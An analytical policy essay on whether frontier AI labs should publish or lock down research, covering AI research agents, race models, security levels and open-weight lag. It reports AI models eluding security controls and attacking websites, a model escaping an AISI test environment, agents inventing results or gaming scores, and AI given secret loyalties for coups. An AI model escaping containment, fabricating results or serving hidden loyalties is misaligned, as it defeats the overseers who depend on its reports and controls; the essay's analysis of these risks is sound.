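The agents did well at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines, and people had to fix only one software bug for them. This surprised the team, since nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors.

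But the agents rejected those hypotheses based on small tests with hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that, although they finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

In fifteen rounds of revision, an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents writing the papers responded by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The reviewer's rejections don't prove that AI can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would also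 have been right.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own views on how to answer the questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the result may already be out of date.

It is harder to tell how much of frontier research is like these projects. Agents do much better when a computer can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues cite the company Prime Intellect, whose agents reportedly beat the human baseline in the NanoGPT speedrun. The agents that METR tested had made only small contributions to the speedrun. Many of the small improvements that Gundlach's team measured can be scored this way, because a program can try a new component and measure whether training takes less compute. An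 agent with enough chips might have found the Chinchilla correction, which came from training many models of different sizes. An agent that drops its boldest idea on the first day seems less likely to have invented the transformer.

### Labour, ideas and checking

Outsiders give a lab labour, different ideas and independent checks on its work. Of these, AI replaces labour most easily. Much of that labour is writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks, and the lab can quickly tell whether the code runs. The lab can also make thousands of copies of a good agent.

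As AI takes over more of the labour of research, good ideas from outside may become more valuable. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with six spent on engineering and four on choosing what to try and judging the results. An outside idea that saves one week of choosing shortens the project by a tenth. If agents do the engineering in almost no time, the project takes four weeks and the same idea shortens it by a quarter. Something similar is already happening inside Anthropic, where Claude writes so much code that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Until AI can also choose what to try and judge the results, this effect weakens the argument for labs to keep their research closed.

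Many copies of a model may not give a lab many different ideas. The copies have the same weights and training data, so they tend to produce similar ideas. Suppose each of twenty researchers has a 90% chance of overlooking a good idea. If they think independently, the chance that all of them overlook it is 0.9 to the power 20, or about 12%. If they all think exactly alike, it is still 90%. Copies of a model fall somewhere in between, because their output is partly random.

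Several experiments suggest that AI copies do tend to pursue similar ideas. In one test described in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), ten agents worked in parallel to improve a small model's training. Their proposals fell into only about 41 distinct groups of ideas, which the paper attributes to the agents' identical prompts. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes a related problem in which agents keep making the few kinds of change that reliably raise their score, even when the underlying system has not really improved.

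On the other hand, *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026), a study of mobile networks, reports that a colleague who used comparable instructions ended up with a different and worse design. An early random choice had sent the search in another direction. A lab can exploit this randomness by starting the same project many times. It can also give its agents different roles or tell them to explore. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), which covers 10,000 experiments, agents running Claude and Gemini converged on one network design and tried others only when their prompts forced them to.

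A lab could also get more variety by using a competitor's model, but the same experiments suggest that this may not help much. Gemini ran 43% of the experiments whose origin was known and probably covered more of the possibilities, but Claude found the best design. Human scientists follow fashions too, but thousands of outsiders bring a mixture of training, tastes and grudges that a lab would have trouble reproducing on purpose. Nobody has measured how much that mixture is worth to a lab with its own AI researchers, but it could be worth a lot for finding a rare idea like the transformer.

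AI is also taking over some of the checking. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. But rerunning an experiment doesn't show whether it was the right experiment. The author who rejected the paper on tables objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. That conclusion would not have followed even if the agent's code had worked perfectly.

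An agent that checks its own work may repeat its mistakes. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) claims that a model tends to confirm hypotheses it has proposed, and tries to counter this by making agents argue in assigned roles, such as sceptic and optimist. If one model plays every role, however, the agents may share an error that none of them notices. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) examined 21 automated research systems and found that 19 gave other researchers no standing way to evaluate, contest or reuse the results. A lab that automates its research in private will probably still need outside people or models to check it, especially on whether its systems are misaligned.

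### What AgentRxiv shows about sharing

AI research agents can also benefit from reading one another's work. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) set up a server where such agents could post papers and read earlier ones. The agents looked for better ways to prompt a small model, GPT-4o mini, to solve the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 test. They worked in teams, called "labs", that planned experiments, ran them and wrote up the results. Each lab wrote 40 papers in the main runs.

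| Arrangement | Score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini without new methods | 70.2% |
| One lab that could not read earlier agent papers | Levelled off at 73.4–73.8% |
| One lab that could read its own earlier papers | 78.2% |
| Three more runs of a single lab | 77.4% on average |
| Three labs that could read one another's papers | 78.7% on average, 79.8% for the best |

Most of the improvement, about four percentage points, came from a lab's access to its own earlier papers, which is more like memory than collaboration. Schmidgall and Moor put the advantage of the three sharing labs over the repeated single runs at 3.4%, apparently by comparing the best of the three with an average, though that comparison gives 3.1%. The difference between the averages is 1.3 percentage points, or six or seven problems out of 500, which could easily be due to chance.

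The three labs together also wrote 120 papers instead of 40 and cost about $280 instead of $92. They reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single lab needed 23. If that means seven papers each, as the scale of the graph suggests, the three had written about 21 in total, so sharing saved a lot of time but hardly any work.

Luck probably raised all the scores a little, because the agents chose their best methods on the same 500 problems that produced the scores. The single lab's best method still improved results on most other tests, but Schmidgall and Moor thought the better discoveries were mainly variations on known techniques. Some agents also invented results, so people had to check the code and output behind every reported score by hand. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, which used a much newer model, did not invent results.

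AgentRxiv therefore supports sharing among AI agents but gives a company no reason to publish, because Anthropic or OpenAI could run such a server internally. The experiment also doesn't test the value of outside scientists. All the agent labs used the same model, and even the agents that couldn't read earlier agent papers could still read the public scientific literature. A better test would give one group of agents only its own lab's work and another group the world's, and compare what they found after a year.

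### When outsiders have AI researchers too

Outsiders can rent AI researchers too, though the argument for closing labs assumes that only the lab gets them. Kirgis and colleagues, who are based mostly at universities and institutes, used commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If AI multiplied everybody's research effort by ten, the outsiders in the first example would still supply a third of the lab's total. If the lab's effort grew 31-fold and the outsiders' grew tenfold, their share would fall to about 14%, far above the 1.6% they would supply if only the lab's effort grew.

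An open community might gain more from AI than a closed lab does, because its members use different models, ask different questions, and can check one another's results. A single lab could have far more agents and still explore fewer directions. The community's advantage would depend on which models outsiders can use and how much computing power they can afford.

Outsiders can get fairly good models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the lead of the top closed model over the top open-weight one at 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models lag by only four months on average. But labs can keep their best systems to themselves, as OpenAI did with the model behind its mathematics manuscripts, and in a fast takeoff a four-month-old model may be far behind.

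Computing power is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI reports that the median person in its research organisation, ranked by use of agents, uses more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. That comes to at least $150,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, the $3,000 that Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent for a whole project would last less than a week. Someone at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000 a day, or at least $1.75 million a year. Few university groups could pay such sums for each member, and experiments need chips as well.

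Outsiders with AI are therefore likely to contribute most where experiments are cheap, such as in theoretical work, research on small models and checks of published claims. They will contribute less to methods whose benefits appear only in the largest training runs, and the findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that these methods produce the biggest gains.

AI could also shorten the delays that make openness unattractive in a short race, because outsiders could build on a paper sooner and the lab could use their findings sooner. In the earlier model, which uses invented numbers, openness widened the lead only in races longer than five years. If AI halved the feedback and copying delays and changed nothing else, openness would widen it in races longer than two and a half years. But the same AI systems might also bring the end of the race closer. If they halved the time left as well,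 a lab that had expected a four-year race would face a two-year one, and it would still do better to keep its methods secret.

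## Whether the first to arrive takes everything

Secrecy protects a lead, but how much a lead is worth depends on how the benefits are divided. In a winner-take-all contest, the first to arrive gets nearly everything. If the benefits are shared, every country gets some, and the leader just gets a larger share. The benefits of electricity were shared, since no country came to dominate the others by building the first power station.

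Openness can help the leader if the prize is shared but hurt it if the first to arrive takes everything. Suppose openness raises the total value of AI from 100 to 120, because more people improve the technology and use it. If the prize is shared and the leader's portion falls from 55% to 52%, the value of that portion still rises from 55 to 62.4. If the first to arrive takes everything and the leader's chance of being first falls from 70% to 55%, its expected prize falls from 70 to 66.

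With these invented numbers, a leader that publishes loses 4 if the contest is winner-take-all and gains 7.4 if it isn't. If it doesn't know which contest it is in, it should publish unless it puts the probability of a winner-take-all contest above about 65%. But a government that mainly fears domination by a rival cares little about a bigger prize. If it counts only the 15-point fall in its chance of winning, it should choose secrecy if that probability is above about 33%.

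### Bostrom on a closer race

Bostrom was mostly concerned with the last stage of a race to superintelligence. If all developers have the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them stay near the front. He expected this to make the race more dangerous.

A leader in a close race can't pause without risking its lead, as Aschenbrenner also argued later. Bostrom thought a pause might be essential, because a lab may have to finish the rest of the AI before it can build part of the control system. A larger group of rivals is also more likely to include a reckless one. If each independently has a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one will is 19% with two rivals and 65% with ten.

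The leader also can't accept a safety measure that makes its AI much worse. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead of everyone else could put up with that for a while, and could use the time to get other countries to agree not to launch faster, less safe systems. (Whether labs would really spend a lead this way is another matter.)

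On the other hand, a closer race makes it less likely that a small group captures the benefits of AI. Some people also hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check, but Bostrom doubted it. Many AIs would not necessarily act in human interests, and labs that share code may build the same flaw into all of them. He also worried about a world with many independent powers if attack proves easier than defence, for example if anyone could cheaply engineer a destructive microbe.

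He tentatively concluded that, for someone who cares equally about all future generations, the dangers of a closer race probably outweigh the benefits. He found a close race easier to defend from the standpoint of people alive today. If the wealth from superintelligence is enormous, getting some of it matters far more to a person than getting a large share rather than a small one. A citizen could reasonably prefer that the wealth be shared, even if their government would rather gamble on getting all of it.

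### Chips or ideas

Who gains from a closer race depends on whether chips or ideas are scarce. If chips are scarce, open research most helps those who can buy the most chips, mainly big companies and rich states. If chips are plentiful and one idea is missing, almost anyone might supply it.

Bostrom used a simple model to show how published ideas help small groups. If a researcher finds a given idea at a rate of *r* per year, a group of *n* researchers has this chance of finding all *k* ideas that an AI requires within *y* years:

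$$\left(1 - e^{-rny}\right)^k$$

Suppose a lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding any one idea in the time available. Ten researchers working together then have about a 63% chance. If the AI requires three ideas and none of them is public, the group is nearly 300 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If two of the ideas are already public, the group is only 6.6 times as likely to succeed.

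Chips look scarce at present. Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology, testified to Congress in April 2026 that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion that year, while Alibaba planned to spend just over $53 billion over three years (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Brookings Institution, 2026). So a published method is unlikely to let a small group overtake the big labs. It could still help China, because the United States would lose its lead in ideas and keep only its lead in chips.

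A lab might try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing now and closing later. Bostrom pointed out that if a lab can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness today doesn't commit it to sharing AGI and gives rivals little reason to slow down. He suggested that developers own stock in one another, so that each would receive part of the gains if another won.

### A model in which teams choose how careful to be

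*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which a race can become more dangerous just because the developers know how close it is.

In the model, each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first, so a team can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

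When a rival succeeds, each losing team gets a payoff of 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. Teams don't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but when it is 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, so the contest is winner-take-all. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out how careful the teams would be in equilibrium, when none of them can do better by changing its own safety level alone. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

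| Teams | Enmity | µ | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team in that position gains little by reducing safety, since it might have won anyway and would then have taken the extra risk for nothing. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the biggest risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader knows exactly how close its nearest rival is and can be only as careful as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which gives it a 70% chance of causing a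 disaster.

In the last row of the table, where enmity is low and cutting corners helps a lot, full information is safer than private information. A team that knows its own strength would therefore make the world safer by revealing it and learning its rivals'. Complete ignorance is probably no longer possible, because labs now compare their models on public tests.

These results concern openness about capabilities, not whether a lab should publish its methods. Each team's capability is fixed from the start, so teams in the model can't learn from each other. Armstrong and colleagues mention shared discoveries only as a way to build trust and so reduce enmity. But their formula for the case of full information suggests that if publishing a method cut the leader's lead by a third, it would also have to cut enmity by a third to keep the leader equally careful. The model also leaves out governments,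 which could use information about capabilities to make labs take precautions.

### What domination would require

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Assuming that superintelligence would give its first owner such a lead goes further than assuming that AI will be very important. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give two conditions for a decisive military advantage. AI would have to make its owner stronger so suddenly that others could neither keep up nor interfere in time. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because the owner could not dominate a rival that could still destroy the owner's cities.

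A fast takeoff might satisfy the first condition, but not necessarily the second. Even a brilliant AI would presumably have to find hidden missiles and submarines or build defences against them, which takes sensors and factories as well as software. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, an unfinished research note, lists outcomes ranging from the first AGI project becoming a de facto world government to competitors soon catching up with it.

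The main alternative to the view that the first country to arrive gains a decisive advantage is that countries gain power from AI by using it widely. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who with Allan Dafoe compared AI to electricity. On this view, a general-purpose technology makes a country stronger as it spreads through the economy and the armed forces, so a country can stay competitive without having the most advanced technology. A six-month lead in the best model would then matter less than how quickly hospitals, factories and armies learned to use a good one.

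Openness might even increase the leader's share of such a prize. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, largely because developers can use and adapt them for little or nothing. Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Chan wants the American government to encourage companies to release strong open models too, because they now leave much of this market to China. But most of these benefits come from open weights rather than published training methods.

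### China's aims

Chan also told Congress that Chinese policymakers were not trying to build AGI. Their "AI Plus" programme promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, health care, education and government. They particularly emphasise robotics, where China's factories and supply chains give it an advantage. Robotics is also a key target of a new $138 billion national investment fund.

This supports the forum commenters who denied that China was racing, but it is weak evidence about what AGI would do, because officials could be wrong to neglect a decisive weapon. Chan attributes their priorities partly to a shortage of chips and money, so those priorities might change if the shortage ended. He also notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about achieving AGI, and that China's military has long wanted to use AI.

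The testimony matters most for what a government should do while it is unsure. If AGI is decisive but China isn't yet pursuing it, a dramatic American lockdown could persuade China to start. Quiet measures, such as guarding model weights and delaying the most valuable papers, are less likely to do so than a national project whose declared aim is military superiority.

### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

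Katzke and Futerman grant the main assumptions behind the case for a race, that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that a race is extremely dangerous if these assumptions hold.

If China believed that an American project would soon leave it defenceless, it might start a war by attacking the project's data centres before the work was finished. This is a particular problem for lock-down. If spies can get into the labs, China keeps pace and the United States gains little by racing, but if they can't, China has more reason to attack. Heavy security may also concentrate the work in a few places, which are easier to destroy in a single strike.

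Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. China might not realise what is at stake, but then the United States has no need to race. The United States might keep its progress secret, but data centres on this scale are hard to hide. Or China might think it can win, but then the race is so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

They are probably too quick to treat an attack as rational, because China would be risking war with a nuclear power now to prevent a loss of security that might never come. They reply that China might expect a limited attack, such as a cyberattack, to lead only to a limited war. That seems possible, and hacking the data centres would be much less risky than bombing them.

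Another danger is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that it is both more likely and worse if the racers are right that AI gives a decisive advantage. AI probably gives such an advantage only if it improves extremely fast, which would also leave developers the least time to find ways to control it. If they fail, they face a system that can defeat the world's strongest armies. This is a good argument against anyone who cites a fast takeoff as a reason to race but ignores it when discussing safety. It doesn't show that losing control is likely, and it doesn't rule out Aschenbrenner's reply that a large enough lead would give the developers time to stop.

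Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. They therefore think inspections could prevent a race even if they were far from perfect.

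The result depends on valuing winning alone at 2. If a country thought it was worth 12, it would race whatever the other did. The two sides therefore disagree more about how bad victory would be than about game theory. Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing makes sense. A government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the government doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were confident that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10%.

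Political scientists also disagree about whether faster development is dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close AGI is, because governments may then miscalculate. Faster development would shorten that period. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, warns that labs are already cutting corners in their hurry. Shortening the period of uncertainty would not be worthwhile if it led to an accident.

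### Security and the reward for racing

Better security could intensify a race even if nobody attacked anything. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to a country that has it alone but only 30 if a rival steals it. With an 80% chance of theft, the expected value is 44. If better security reduces that chance to 20%, the expected value rises to 86, and the country has nearly twice as much reason to hurry. Its rival also has more reason to start its own project, because it can no longer count on stealing the result.

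The risk of theft does not deter all investment. Investors have put enormous sums into American labs, although Harris and Harris believe that Chinese spies are already inside all of them. Companies can earn a lot from customers even if a foreign state has a copy of their model. The risk probably deters a government more if it wants AGI mainly for military superiority, since a stolen copy would destroy much of the advantage it was paying for.

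Weak security would still be a bad way to discourage racing, because terrorists could steal models too. The argument better supports combining security with something that makes losing the race less frightening, such as a credible promise to share the benefits.

### Who wins inside the winning country

A country can be the first to build transformative AI and still leave most of its citizens with nothing. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, including in a democracy. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. If AI systems replaced them, citizens would lose the protection that such refusals provide.

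Forethought describes three ways this could happen. A president might insist that military robots obey him personally. The head of a lab might give its AI systems a secret loyalty, which they could then build into later systems, including those the army buys. Or a small group might have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. All three require AI well beyond what existed in 2025, and the first two also require governments or armies to rely on it heavily.

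Locking down research most directly affects whether one group has sole use of the best systems. Labs already use new models internally for months before releasing them, which would be a huge head start in a fast takeoff. Secrecy rules would make this worse if they allowed only a handful of executives and officials to use the best systems. Those people could also hide how capable the systems were, especially once AI had replaced the researchers who might have told outsiders.

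But security can also protect against a coup. Forethought wants labs to guard their models against their own executives, for instance by having several people review all the code and by dividing the work between separate teams. A foreign spy could also insert a secret loyalty into a model if the lab is easy to break into. So the main problem with lock-down is that it could keep out the people who are supposed to watch the lab's leaders.

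Those people don't need published algorithms. Forethought recommends that labs tell their staff, independent auditors and legislators from all major parties what their systems can do, who is using them and for what. Auditors would also need to see training data, and ideally code, to look for secret loyalties. Labs could do all of this while keeping strict secrecy towards China, although each additional person who knows a secret could leak it.

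Armstrong and colleagues thought that merging teams was the most helpful way to reduce their number and so make a race safer. Forethought agrees that centralising development in a single national project could reduce racing and improve security. But a merger would also remove the rival labs that could check the leader's systems for hidden loyalties, and it would leave the army dependent on a single supplier. Forethought's tentative guess, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

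## Whether secrets can be kept, and what keeping them costs

Even if the first country to develop transformative AI takes all the gains, secrecy helps it only if its labs can keep their secrets. The simplest measure is to stop publishing, but publishing is only one of the five main ways knowledge gets out.

| Route | What a rival can get | Does an end to publication close it? | What would narrow it |
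|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Methods and results, sometimes code or weights | Yes | Delays, selective release |
| Staff who change jobs | Methods and practical skill | No | Vetting, fewer people who know each secret |
| Talk | The main idea, seldom the details | No | Compartments, discretion |
| Espionage | Anything, including weights | No | Computer and building security |
| Products | Proof that something works, and outputs to train on | No | Limits on who may use a model and what it reveals |

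When a method is kept secret instead of published, rivals have more reason to get it by other routes, such as hiring or bribing the people who know it.

Situational Awareness described labs where thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks, and where a Chinese lab could offer any of them $100 million to switch employers. Aschenbrenner thought only dozens of people needed to know the details of any one breakthrough. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of passing it on in a given year. The chance that at least one person does so that year is about 86% if 2,000 people know the secret and about 5% if 50 do.

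His evidence that companies can keep such secrets comes from trading firms. People at these firms told him that an hour's conversation could wipe out their advantage over competitors, yet the firms stay ahead. That is a good reason to think a lab could stop gossip and poaching. But a trading firm doesn't let the public query its trading program, and it probably isn't any intelligence agency's top priority.

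A publication policy does little to prevent theft by staff. Linwei Ding, the convicted Google engineer, copied internal files, which he could have done even if Google had stopped publishing altogether. The security specialist Thiergart (2025), apparently describing the same case in *Security*, mentioned more than 500 documents about chip design.

### What fits in a conversation

An architecture such as the transformer spreads easily because a good engineer can rebuild it from a short description. Thiergart notes that an algorithmic secret may be a couple of lines of code. By contrast, a model with two trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at one byte per parameter, so a data centre can make copying it very slow by limiting outgoing traffic.

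Large training environments don't spread easily between labs. These are the simulated tasks in which a model practises during reinforcement learning, along with the software that scores its attempts. A rival that learns in conversation that a lab trains its models on thousands of realistic office tasks still has to build its own. A spy could copy the files, but that is a much bigger theft than overhearing an idea.

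Skills tied to particular hardware are also hard to transfer. An engineer who knows how to keep a huge cluster of Nvidia chips running will find much of that knowledge less useful at a company that uses different chips. Code optimized for one chip may need rewriting for another.

Ending publication protects a simple idea only until it leaks some other way, which may not take long. It protects a complicated method better, because a rival without the paper would have to recruit several people or steal many files.

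### RAND's five security levels

The 2024 RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* ranks a lab's security by the strongest attacker the lab could probably stop from stealing its weights.

| Level | Attacker the lab could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state agencies |
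| SL5 | Most of those agencies' top-priority operations |

For SL5, RAND imagined an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The experts it consulted disagreed about what would stop such an operation. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could be a serious obstacle.

Labs don't announce their security level, but Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that the most advanced might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Labs have probably improved since then, but the events of 2026 don't suggest that they are close to SL5. Ding and Anderson's Bloomberg article *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI eluded security controls over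 the summer and attacked other organisations' websites. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Nobody stole model weights in these incidents, but they are relevant to SL5 because Thiergart thinks that labs aiming for it must treat their own AI systems as possible insider threats.

Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. The task force aims to give American labs the option of SL5 security within three years, or by about May 2028, though the labs would still have to decide whether to use it. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder is mid-2028, so on his forecast there is about an even chance that the security will come too late. Thiergart thought the work needed to happen in one to two years.

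The task force has to secure buildings, staff, suppliers and software together. Thiergart wants labs to simplify their systems radically, because every extra component gives an attacker another way in. She doesn't know whether a lab could still serve customers at SL5. If it couldn't, it would lose the revenue that pays for its research.

She also argues that labs need this security even if China catches up. Once AI does most AI research, a country could lose the race because of a few weeks' delay, so two evenly matched rivals would each have a strong reason to sabotage the other's systems. Aschenbrenner's argument is mostly about theft, which matters less to a rival that has already caught up.

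### How far behind the followers are

If the leader could keep its methods secret, followers might fall steadily further behind. The available measurements compare open-weight models, mostly Chinese, with the best closed ones.

| Test | Period | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
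| AISI's cyber tests | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's test on furniture assembly | 2026 | About 7 months |

The lag has grown slightly on the general index and shrunk on cyber tasks, so the table shows no clear trend. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and concerns visual reasoning about photos of furniture.

For each day, Epoch AI calculates the lag by taking the best open-weight model available and finding the latest date at which the best closed model was not significantly better. This method favors open models, because Epoch AI resamples its benchmark data many times and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5% of the samples. If the open model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months instead of four. The average gap in capability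 was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month gap into nearly eight months. It also notes, however, that people often run private tests on open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse. The gap may also be larger because closed labs keep some of their best models to themselves, so outsiders can't include them in comparisons.

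The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published that July, found that it matched closed models from February on 70 short tasks, but only matched a closed model from November 2025 on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI cautioned that the result doesn't predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

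So far, Kimi K3 has not caught up with the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, using 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. The leading American models averaged 76.2% with their safeguards off, and Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

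### Why the lag does not show who copied

A four-month lag could have different causes. A Chinese lab that would be a year behind on its own might be only four months behind because leaks save it eight months. A more talented lab might be four months behind without learning anything from leaks. Perfect security would widen the gap to a year in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second.

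Release dates can also understate the leader's advantage. A rival that launches four months after the leader may be much further behind in research if the leader used its model internally for months before releasing it.

American labs had largely stopped describing their methods by 2024, and their rivals' lag has since gone from three months to four on Epoch AI's measure. Such a small increase suggests that published papers were not what kept the rivals close. But the rivals may have replaced the papers with recruits, stolen files or the outputs of American models, rather than inventing everything themselves.

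In 2026, American labs and the US government accused Chinese labs of training on the outputs of American models. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, according to The Decoder. He also claimed that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by American export controls.

The Decoder treats Kimi K3's uneven results as some support for this. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would get few examples of that skill. It might then do well on general tests and badly on cyber tests, as Kimi K3 does. But a company that put less effort into training its model on cyber skills would get the same pattern. A record of Moonshot's accounts collecting Fable's answers on a large scale would be better evidence. Anthropic might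 have such a record, but outsiders don't.

If rivals do keep up by training on outputs, a lab would have to limit who uses its products or what those products reveal.

### When 90% of the speed is enough

Aschenbrenner is right that working at 90% of the present pace is better than losing the whole advantage, but he is comparing a world in which everything leaks with one in which nothing does.

In between, the result depends on how much security reduces leakage. If a lab at full speed leaks a share *L* of its progress, it keeps 1 − *L* to itself. If security cuts its speed to *s* and its leakage to *L′*, it keeps *s* × (1 − *L′*). Security therefore increases the lab's exclusive progress only if

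$$L' < 1 - \frac{1 - L}{s}$$

Suppose 60% of a lab's research leaks when it works at full speed, so it keeps 40% secret. If security measures slow its research by 10%, the lab ends up with more secret research only if they also cut leakage below 55.6%. If they slow it by 30%, leakage must fall below 42.9%.

| Leakage at full speed | Leakage must fall below, if security slows the lab by 10% | By 30% | By 50% |
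|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 88.9% | 85.7% | 80% |
| 60% | 55.6% | 42.9% | 20% |
| 30% | 22.2% | Cannot pay | Cannot pay |
| 10% | Cannot pay | Cannot pay | Cannot pay |

Aschenbrenner's comparison belongs in the first row, where any reduction in leakage is worth any slowdown short of a complete stop. He may be right even if the true share that leaks is lower, because when leakage is high, a small reduction is enough to justify a 10% slowdown. But his argument fails if little leaks now, or if the measures slow research much more than he assumed. Nobody has measured the share that leaks, and we can't infer it from how far open models lag.

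If the rival also makes discoveries independently, the thresholds stay the same but security achieves less. Suppose a lab makes 10 units of progress at full speed and leaks 60%, which leaves it 4 units that its rival lacks. With security, it makes 9 units and leaks 30%, which leaves it 6.3, so giving up 1 unit of progress gains it 2.3 units of advantage. If the rival would independently discover half of what doesn't leak, the advantage grows only from 2 units to 3.15, so giving up the same unit of progress gains 1.15.

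Several labs may also know the same secret. If three labs each have a 30% chance of leaking it, the chance that it gets out is about 66%. If one lab cuts its own chance to 10%, the overall chance falls only to 56%, but if all three do so, it falls to 27%. A lab that tightens security alone therefore does little to protect the secret, and it works more slowly than its competitors. Aschenbrenner saw this as a tragedy of the commons, in which every lab would benefit from stricter security but none wants to go first. He also thought that tightening security gradually would slow research less than a sudden crackdown just before superintelligence.

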